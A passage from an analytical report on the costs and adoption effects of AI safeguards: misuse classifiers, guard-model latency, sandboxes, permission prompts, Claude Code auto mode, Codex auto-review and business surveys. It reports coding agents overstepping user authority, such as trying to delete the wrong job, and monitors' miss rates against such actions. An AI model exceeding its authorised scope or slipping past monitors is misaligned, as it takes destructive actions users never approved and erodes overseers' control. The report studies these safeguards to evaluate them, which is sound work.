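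An average score can also hide how much a safeguard affects particular users. When the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on its benchmarks, counting every fallback as a failure lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. But the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguard would have made the model close to useless for a biologist, though a programmer might never have noticed it.

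Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Nobody outside the company can check that estimate, but the reasoning is plausible, since a crude filter can bring the release date forward for most users while shutting others out.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. Most of the gain went to people asking health and classroom questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

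Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session on average. Part of the reduction comes from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The reduction also follows an earlier increase in false alarms, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the classifier introduced after the 2026 pause flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and its safeguards remain more likely to trigger than those on the weaker Opus 5.

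So far, engineers have cut the cost of screening a given model quickly, sometimes within months, but a more capable model can raise the cost again.

### The wait for each answer

Screening also takes time. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) breaks down the delay for the simplest arrangement, in which one filter reads the request and another waits for the complete answer:

L = T(request filter) + T(model) + T(answer filter) + 2 × T(network)

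The same paper cites delays of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. The range is wide partly because some filters reason before giving a verdict and others give only the verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested one filter of each kind on 500 prompts, using the same type of chip. The filter that reasoned took 0.664 seconds per prompt, and the other took 0.067. Developers of products with many users tend to want filters that give only a verdict. The filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) produces a single token, allow or block, and its target is to finish 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds, not counting network time.

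A filter can also work while the model is still writing. Let r be the time it needs for one decision and g the time the model needs for one token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the ratio

ρ = r / g

If ρ is below 1, the filter's decision arrives before the next token is due, so most of the filter's work overlaps with the model's. A filter with a billion parameters took 3.7 milliseconds per decision. The smaller of two Llama models took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so ρ was about 0.38. The larger one took 99.2 milliseconds, so ρ was about 0.04. Large, slow models are therefore the easiest to screen without a noticeable wait.

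Some delay usually remains. In tests of another streaming filter, *ADTGuard* (2026), a 512-token reply took 10.8 seconds instead of 9.6, about 12% longer. The first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104. Users might notice the extra second, but it doesn't affect when a model is released.

### Containers and virtual machines

Isolation adds little to an agent's response time, because the agent spends most of that time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, a program that filters a container's system calls before they reach the kernel. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while one model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. It also made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower, but the paper reports no meaningful effect on how fast the agents responded.

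*Airlock* (2026) tests a much stricter design with two virtual machines. The agent runs in one, and the other holds the real passwords, checks every file request and network connection, and keeps a log that the agent can't alter. The agent gets only fake passwords, which the second machine swaps for real ones when a request goes to an approved address. The design raised the system's own processing time per task by 33%, but the whole task took only 7% longer. If the model's running time didn't change, work outside the model originally took up about a fifth of the task time (7/33).

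The 7% is a rough guide. No commercial processor with the necessary security features was available, so the researchers emulated those features on a low-cost circuit board. The figure would also rise as models get faster. If the model's responses took half as long and nothing else changed, the same sandbox would add about 12%, because the time it adds would be a larger share of a shorter task.

Starting a sandbox also takes time. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that Firecracker, a program for running very small virtual machines, boots one in a few hundred milliseconds. A 200-millisecond boot adds 0.03% to a ten-minute job, but booting a new machine for a 50-millisecond Python call makes the call take five times as long. *Sandlock* (2026) raises this objection to containers and virtual machines, and proposes confining such short calls with Linux's built-in controls, with a target start-up time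 below 10 milliseconds.

Sandboxes may hinder users more by breaking functions than by adding delay. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five sandboxes for coding agents, each built on small virtual machines. Two of them, including SideKernel itself, passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12, so even the best failed four. The paper cautions against generalising from this result because the five products have different purposes. But a programmer whose usual tools stop working has a reason to switch the sandbox off, and speed tests would not capture that.

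### Why false alarms decide whether monitoring scales

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes 10,000 false alerts. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, the company needs about 833 hours of review every day, the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it needs about 83 hours, or ten or eleven people. The general formula is

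hours of review = actions × false-alarm rate × minutes per alert / 60

The reviewers' workload grows in proportion to use, so a company with the less accurate monitor would have to hire another 104 reviewers to let its agents do twice as much. It would probably cap the agents' work or stop reading most of the alerts long before that.

False alarms also make real problems harder to find. If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches all ten, reviewers will find one real problem in about every thousand alerts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one in about every hundred at 0.1%. At the higher rate, reviewers are likely to develop approval fatigue.

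Accuracy matters even more if every alert stops the agent until someone answers. If false alarms occur at random during a task of 200 actions, the chance of at least one interruption is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) at the higher rate and about 18% at the lower one. Someone would have to stay available for almost every task with the first monitor, while most tasks could run unattended overnight with the second.

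A two-stage monitor can spare people most of this work. If a monitor of agents matched the rates that Cunningham and colleagues reported for chat traffic, its first stage would flag 55,000 of the million actions, which would take about 4,600 hours to check by hand. But the second stage is software, and it would leave only 500 for people to check, which would take about 42 hours. Agents' actions may well be harder to judge than requests about weapons, so these figures are only an illustration of the method.

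False-alarm rates should be compared at a given level of protection, since a monitor that never fires has a rate of zero. Anthropic's prototype favored protection over a low false-alarm rate and refused 44% of traffic. A developer under pressure to cut costs could do the opposite by raising the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Only a more accurate monitor can reduce the review work without missing more real attacks.

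### Whether a label wins users

A certificate solves the lemons problem only if it reflects real quality and changes what buyers do. An experiment could test both by showing participants AI systems of known quality, with labels that match the quality for some and not for others.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) tested only the first point, by comparing people's answers about AI in cars when it was labeled "trustworthy" or "reliable". The "trustworthy" label had no statistically significant effect on whether people trusted automotive AI to act in their best interest (p = 0.54) or felt positive toward it.

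Labels may still affect trust despite this null result. On the usual reading of the study's statistics, the label could have lowered the odds of a more trusting answer by as much as 20% or raised them by as much as 55%. Both labels are compliments, so comparing them gives little evidence about how a label compares with no label. The two questions also come from a longer questionnaire. They concerned automotive AI in general rather than a tested product, so the label could not have reflected real quality.

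People are more positive about labels when researchers simply ask for their opinions. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), most comments on whether AI labels would deserve trust were positive. The interviewees disagreed about who should issue the labels. One wanted a central body, so that companies could not make up their own, while others thought it would be enough if anyone could inspect the certification method. Developers saw less need for a label because they choose and check the models themselves. The label was hypothetical, and none of the interviewees had to decide whether to buy anything.

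### An early trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller kind of outside check, which borrows from business accounting, and a small-scale trial of it. An outside assessor interviews everyone involved in an AI project, from executives to the people it affects, and collects the project's data, code and documents. The assessor then rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading" and writes a report with a grade and recommendations.

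Two members of the research team carried out the pilots. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about a discontinued tool for tagging business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a system, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance. Six outside experts also gave their opinions of the process after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it comprehensive and easy to learn, though one found it less applicable to general-purpose systems, which include frontier models.

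This was a small usability study, and the researchers call its evidence exploratory. They recruited the experts through their own contacts and onward referrals. They did not collect the data, performance records or documents in either pilot, so half the process went untested. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which might gain from a market in AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that funded the research, alongside public money.

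The study did not measure whether assurance speeds adoption, and some participants' comments suggest it may not. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to such a check, because internal teams already know the business and the system. Others worried about the money and time it would take. The interviews for the housing system would have taken 7 to 14 hours, not including analysis.

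The document-tagging tool does suggest one way an early outside check could save time. Leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it. Those staff disliked it in testing, and it never went into use. Kim and colleagues argue that a review at the planning stage would have made this failure cheaper. That is a reasonable inference from one case, but the saving would have come from dropping or changing a bad project early, and a certificate would not have won over staff who had not asked for the tool.

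To show real effects, according to the paper, researchers would have to assign the process to organisations at random and follow them over time. Sandboxing would need the same kind of test, but none of the studies described here randomly gave some users or companies a sandbox and others none, then compared how much work they handed over to AI. The isolation tests measure a sandbox's computing overhead, not whether people who have one use agents sooner or more.

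## Usage data from sandboxed and monitored coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can count how often an agent stops to ask for permission with and without a sandbox. These counts are the most direct evidence that sandboxing lets people give an AI system more freedom. Nearly all of them come from the companies themselves, and some cover only the companies' own staff. Anthropic has published the most data of this kind, all of it about Claude Code.

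### From asking first to a sandbox

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products*, this was workable only because the typical user is a developer who can read a command and judge what it would do. But users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts, and approval fatigue showed up within weeks.

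In October 2025, Anthropic added the built-in sandbox, which uses controls already present in macOS and Linux. By default, commands can write only inside the workspace (the project folder) and have no network access. The user is prompted only about steps that would cross these limits. For example, an agent fixing a bug can change files in the workspace and run the tests without a prompt. If it then tries to download a software package from an unfamiliar address, a separate program that handles all network traffic from the sandbox holds the request until the user decides whether to allow that address.

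Anthropic's original announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. A customer whose projects depend on many outside services would probably see a smaller drop, because more of the agent's steps would cross the sandbox boundary.

Suppose a long task triggers 100 prompts and the user takes 20 seconds to read and answer each one, or about 33 minutes in total. With 84% fewer prompts, the sandbox would leave 16, which would take about 5 minutes and save the user 28. The sandbox saves the most time for people who read the prompts carefully, since a user who clicks "approve" after two seconds would save less than three minutes.

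The agent can also work longer between stops. In a ten-hour task with evenly spaced prompts, it would stop every 6 minutes without the sandbox and about every 37 minutes with it. A developer could leave it alone over lunch, but not overnight. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs, since some of the agent's tools operate outside it.

Claude Code's cloud version, launched at the same time, runs the whole session inside the sandbox. Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, tried it before launch. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*, he describes it as effectively Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, running in Anthropic's container.

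None of this shows that users finished more tasks or that Anthropic won more customers. An agent that runs uninterrupted for half an hour may spend that time on the wrong approach, which the user might have noticed at a permission prompt. A drop in prompts also doesn't show that the agent is safe, because turning off every permission check would eliminate prompts entirely.

### Whether the prompts protected anyone

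A sandbox that removes most permission prompts also removes a real check if users read those prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which draws on newer data, reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether they read carefully, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they pay less attention to the prompts, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

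Anthropic tested the question more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

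These testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. That would not explain why they did worse in longer sessions, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this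 more often than those who didn't.

People doing a related task, reviewing finished code, also show signs of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The study found that the rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to the agents' code improving over that time.

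Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script allows any command in the script.

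So the sandbox probably removes a weaker check than the prompts were meant to provide. It also may not always give agents more freedom. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Some of these sessions may run inside containers, as Anthropic advises. In the others, adding a sandbox would reduce the agent's freedom. The 84% figure is therefore a gain only for people who would otherwise answer prompts.

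### Auto mode as a replacement for the prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Auto mode, released in March 2026, uses a classifier to answer approval prompts instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the aim was to let users start a large task and walk away, which frequent approval prompts had made impossible.

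Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, since developers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. The classifier works in two stages, like Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the quick first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second stage cut this to 0.4%.

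At that rate, a task of 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, but a block does not normally stop the work. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It prompts a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt, so the monitor is much less of an obstacle to unattended work.

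The second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. The complete system catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The 83% figure is based on 52 real cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 91%. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

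Other tests give very different results because they use different cases. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode with artificial cases, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an outside stress test, reports a much worse result. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it shows that the classifier struggles when the user's instructions are ambiguous.

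Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it depends on how often the system flags sessions in each mode. If the system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have slightly more serious harm per session overall.

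Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Pull requests are closer to finished work than prompts are. But developers who let agents run for long stretches are likely to choose auto mode and would probably produce more pull requests anyway.

Gusto, another customer, adopted auto mode for a different reason. Frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, and auto mode let them avoid the prompts while keeping a monitor in place. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. In such a company, monitoring may give engineers little freedom that they weren't about to take anyway, but it makes that freedom easier for the employer to accept.

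In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. A later version of Claude Code extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most new users now start with an agent that acts without asking unless the monitor flags an action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

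### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses both sandboxing and monitoring, and its usage figures show how much each contributes. In its default mode, Codex runs commands inside a sandbox and asks a person for approval when it needs to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a newer mode in which a second AI agent answers these requests instead, and illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

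Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720, about one action in 14, would each have interrupted a person in the default mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, about once every 3,300 actions. The sandbox also reduces the work of monitoring, because the reviewing agent examines only about 7% of the actions.

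The third set of figures comes from the code editor Cursor. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The table applies each company's result to the earlier example of 100 prompts at 20 seconds each.

| Agent | Comparison | Reduction in stops | Time left of 33 minutes | Whose usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
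| Claude Code | With and without the sandbox | 84% | About 5 minutes | Anthropic's staff |
| Cursor | Sandboxed and unsandboxed agents | 40% | 20 minutes | Not stated |
| Codex | A second agent or a person answers at the sandbox boundary | About 99.5% | About 10 seconds | OpenAI's staff |

These percentages can't be used to rank the products. Codex had a sandbox in both halves of its comparison, so its 99.5% measures what the monitor added. The Cursor figure may also reflect differences between the people who use the sandbox and those who don't. In February 2026, only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox.

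Cursor's experience also shows that agents need to understand a sandbox's limits to benefit from it. In early tests, sandboxed agents kept retrying blocked commands without changing their permissions. Haugland and his colleagues rewrote the error messages to identify the limit that had caused the failure and, in some cases, to suggest requesting wider access. The agents then recovered from failures much better, and their test scores improved significantly. Without this change, the sandbox could have reduced interruptions but wasted time on repeated failures.

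All three companies benefit when customers trust their agents with longer tasks, and they publish totals rather than the underlying records, so there is good reason to doubt the exact sizes of these effects. The direction is easier to believe, because an agent that asks permission only at a boundary will almost always ask less often than one that asks before every command. The companies also follow some of their own advice. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes settings that require its staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox, and sessions with automatic review now account for most of the text that Codex's desktop version processes inside OpenAI. Zed, the maker of another code editor, also sandboxes its agent's command and web tools by default.

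Independent researchers have not reproduced the drop in prompts, but they have asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that permission decisions depend partly on where the agent runs, and that people were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access. These findings support the idea that containment leads to more freedom, but the evidence is what developers say they would do rather than what they did after they got a sandbox.

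In Yan's experiment, however, rules that some participants wrote in advance about which consequences to allow blocked less overreach than either human approval of each action or automated review. Such rules are not a sandbox, but a sandbox also depends on someone choosing its limits well, and a user who finds the limits annoying may set them too loosely. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything.

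### How freedom grows with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026, based on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

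Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the second approach requires users to notice problems in time, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or several agents work at once.

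Growing trust may not be the only cause of the doubling. People who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, as Anthropic noted in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Part of the increase may therefore come from users who wanted the agent to have more independence from the start but took time to find the setting.

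The longest runs also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th-percentile turn length rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The sandbox came out in October 2025, so it may have helped. But the figures do not separate sandboxed sessions from others, and in The Decoder, Anthropic attributes the increase to a mixture of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Most people still used the agent for short pieces of work, so the extra freedom was concentrated in a small share of sessions.

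The study describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If that is right, better containment could lead people to give models more autonomy even if the models themselves don't improve. Anthropic's own practice partly fits this account. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. The company credits both safeguards and model training, so sandboxes alone don't explain the change. It also still held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of how much damage the model could do.

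### Three designs and their costs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox design for each of three products, depending on what the agent needs to access and how well the user can supervise it. The capped-loss argument doesn't account for these differences in design or for the different drawbacks that come with them. The May 2026 post compares the three designs as follows.

| Design | Isolation cost | Reliance on the user | Blast radius |
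|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (code run in the Claude.ai chat service) | Starting a container | None | The container on Anthropic's servers |
| Local sandbox with human approval (Claude Code) | Little delay | The user must understand shell commands | The local workspace |
| Sealed virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Starting a full virtual machine | None | The folders the user shares with it |

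An agent in the server container can do users the least damage because it cannot touch their computers. But it can also do less for them, since it has no access to their own files and its workspace disappears after the session. Claude Code can work directly on a developer's project, which makes it more useful and more dangerous. The developer has to judge its requests to leave the sandbox.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and its typical user can't be expected to know whether a command will delete the wrong files. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine that it cannot leave by asking for approval. The user chooses which folders to share and can make them read-only or prevent the agent from deleting anything. This boundary mainly affects who can use an agent, because it lets people without technical knowledge hand over work on their own files, which would not be safe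 if they had to judge each command themselves.

This design had drawbacks that a count of prompts doesn't measure. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user and decides what to do next outside the machine, but kept running code inside it. If the machine failed, Claude could then still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security. It also moved some locally installed add-ons out of the machine, because updates to the machine kept breaking them and some needed to work with other programs on the user's computer.

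Cursor rejected virtual machines for its agent on Macs because they started too slowly and used too much memory. It chose the same lightweight macOS control that Claude Code uses. Developers may therefore choose a weaker boundary over the strongest one if the strongest makes the product too slow or unreliable, and a company that considers only the reduction in risk will overestimate how many people will accept the stronger boundary. Even the stronger designs sometimes fail, and Anthropic has reported several cases in which attackers or testers got around its controls.

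Some business customers objected to the isolation itself. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors every computer for signs of an attack. When these companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why the software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that isolated Claude also blocked the software's access, so all of the agent's activity appeared as a single process whose contents nobody could inspect.

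Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity after the fact, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A company whose compliance rules require it to monitor every computer may have to delay or reject Cowork, or negotiate an exception. Anthropic does not say how many customers did any of these, but it advises other developers to "budget for this conversation early".

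## Surveys of organisations, and the terms set by buyers and insurers

The security teams that questioned Claude Cowork worked for companies that were already considering an agent. Most organisations are not that far along, and when statisticians ask why they don't use AI, they usually say they have no use for it or lack the skills. Worries about privacy and the law are much more common among firms that have seriously considered AI, although these firms still cite lack of expertise most often.

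### How many organisations use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several American surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that 78% of the workforce worked for a firm that used it. Both could be roughly right, because the first figure counts every firm equally and the second gives more weight to firms with more employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms, but they employ 56% of the workforce and use AI the most.

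The wording of the question also affects the results. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, and reported AI use among manufacturers rose by 159%. That increase was larger than the 68% growth in use across all firms during the last year of the old question.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, is the most recent large survey. Of the 1,719 people who responded in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. This is far above the Census figure, partly because 36% of the respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey sells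 advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing strong demand and room for improvement.

Among respondents from those large organisations, 40% said their employer was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before.

The rise from 27% to 40% suggests that large organisations are not waiting for thorough audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the lowest of their four audit levels as the peak of current practice, so most of this growth probably happened without deeper audits. More organisations might have scaled agents if deeper audits had been common. About one in five respondents said operating costs, such as the price of the computing that agents use, had limited their organisation's use of AI.

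### The reasons firms give for not using AI

Official surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all collect data on barriers to AI, but from different kinds of firms. The US Census Bureau asks businesses that do not plan to use AI in the next six months. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers from North Carolina, where adoption is close to the national average. The survey ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses across the country responded, but the response rate was only around 10%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Even a sample this large may be misleading if the firms that responded differ from those that did not.

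The British figures come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They asked firms without AI what was preventing them from adopting it, and firms with AI what had prevented them in the past.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the reasons given by firms that considered AI but did not adopt it. These firms are the most useful group for judging whether better assurance would win customers, because they had already weighed up the technology. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), compares the answers for 2024 and 2025. The figure for cost comes from AI World. In all three surveys, firms could give more than one reason.

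| Reason | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | All UK firms | EU firms that considered AI but did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI | 63% | 71% | 21% (2024) |
| Lack of skills or knowledge | 22% (knowledge), 6% (skilled workers) | 60% | 70% |
| Unclear law or regulation | No figure | 28% | 54% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | Not an option | 53% |
| Cost | 7% | 23% | 38% |

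The columns probably differ largely because some groups were closer to adopting AI than others. A firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to check a vendor's security, so a ranking based on all non-users understates concerns that arise later. DSIT's results fit this explanation. Among firms that planned to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as a barrier, compared with 28% of all firms. But a lack of skills was still a more common barrier among the firms planning to adopt, at 68%.

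Privacy is also the concern that grew most among the European firms, from 49% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. However, because 70% of these firms lacked expertise, even perfect data protection could have won over at most 30% of them. Firms held back by privacy concerns make up only about 8% of all European businesses, according to Euronews (2026).

Only some safeguards would address these concerns. A sandbox that keeps an agent away from customer records would help a firm that fears a leak, and an audit of how the developer protects its users' data might too. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would not help that firm, though it may be important for other reasons.

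### Concerns that matter a great deal to a few firms

DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier to adoption because 80% of the firms that named them called them significant, but only 22% of firms named them. Multiplying the two percentages for each barrier, as in the table, gives an estimate of the share of all UK firms that considered it significant.

| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of these, firms that called it significant | Share of all firms |
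|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| No tools or platforms for developing models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate or scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

On this measure, ethical concerns fall from first place to near the bottom. They may still be decisive for the firms that have them, but resolving them would affect fewer than half as many firms as finding a use for AI in the firms that lack one.

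DSIT's list of answers did not include security, safety or a lack of trust in the product. A firm worried about an agent leaking its customer list would have had to choose something like "ethical concerns" or "other", so the survey can't show that such worries are rare.

Researchers also interviewed 100 of the firms at greater length. Data security and the accuracy of AI's output were the most common challenges in using it safely, but most firms said that concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed deployment. Firms without AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they didn't understand how it would work in their business, which a certificate for a model would do little to explain. Interviewees said it would help to have funding, training, clearer regulation and industry standards, and examples that had already worked elsewhere.

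Most of the British evidence concerns fairly simple uses of AI. In spring 2025, 85% of the firms with AI used it for tasks such as writing text, and only 7% used agents. Firms were more likely to face significant barriers with agents (32%) than with text tools (18%). Two-thirds of the firms using AI said people did significant checking of its output, which is easier for a draft letter than for an agent's changes to hundreds of files. The finding that distrust rarely delays deployment may therefore not apply to agents.

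Surveys of small British firms give conflicting results. DIGIT reports a YouGov survey in which 49% of those not planning to use AI cited data privacy and security, more than twice the share in North Carolina. But in Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*, the main barriers were cost (53%) and skills (46%). The underlying report, *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, covers 1,320 firms and concludes that they mostly face practical obstacles, including a need for proof that AI works. Enterprise Nation has an interest in this result, because it presents its own Tech Hub scheme as the answer. These firms also seem to want proof that AI is useful more than proof that it is safe, so an account of a similar shop saving ten hours a week might satisfy them better than an audit.

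According to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026), more recent official figures put AI use among British firms with at least ten employees at 35% in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023, and 41% reported no barriers. The article also quotes a director at the software company Nexthink, who says leaders hold back because they can't see how their staff use AI or whether it is safe. That would be an argument for monitoring, but Nexthink has a commercial interest in it.

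Some employees may use AI before their employer has approved it. In the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 18.9% of firms say they used AI in the previous two weeks, while 23.2% say their employees used it for work in the previous six months. Smith suggests that staff may be adopting AI sooner than their employers, but the longer period could account for some or all of the gap.

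### Whether better governance leads to more deployment

One result in McKinsey's survey seems to support the case for safeguards. Tinkoff and colleagues compare 92 "high performers" with 1,429 other respondents. The high performers credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and describe its value as significant. They are much more likely to work on reducing the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, and to have decided when a person must check its output. Their organisations are also twice as likely to be scaling coding agents (40% against 20%) and 2.7 times as likely to be scaling other agents (40% against 15%).

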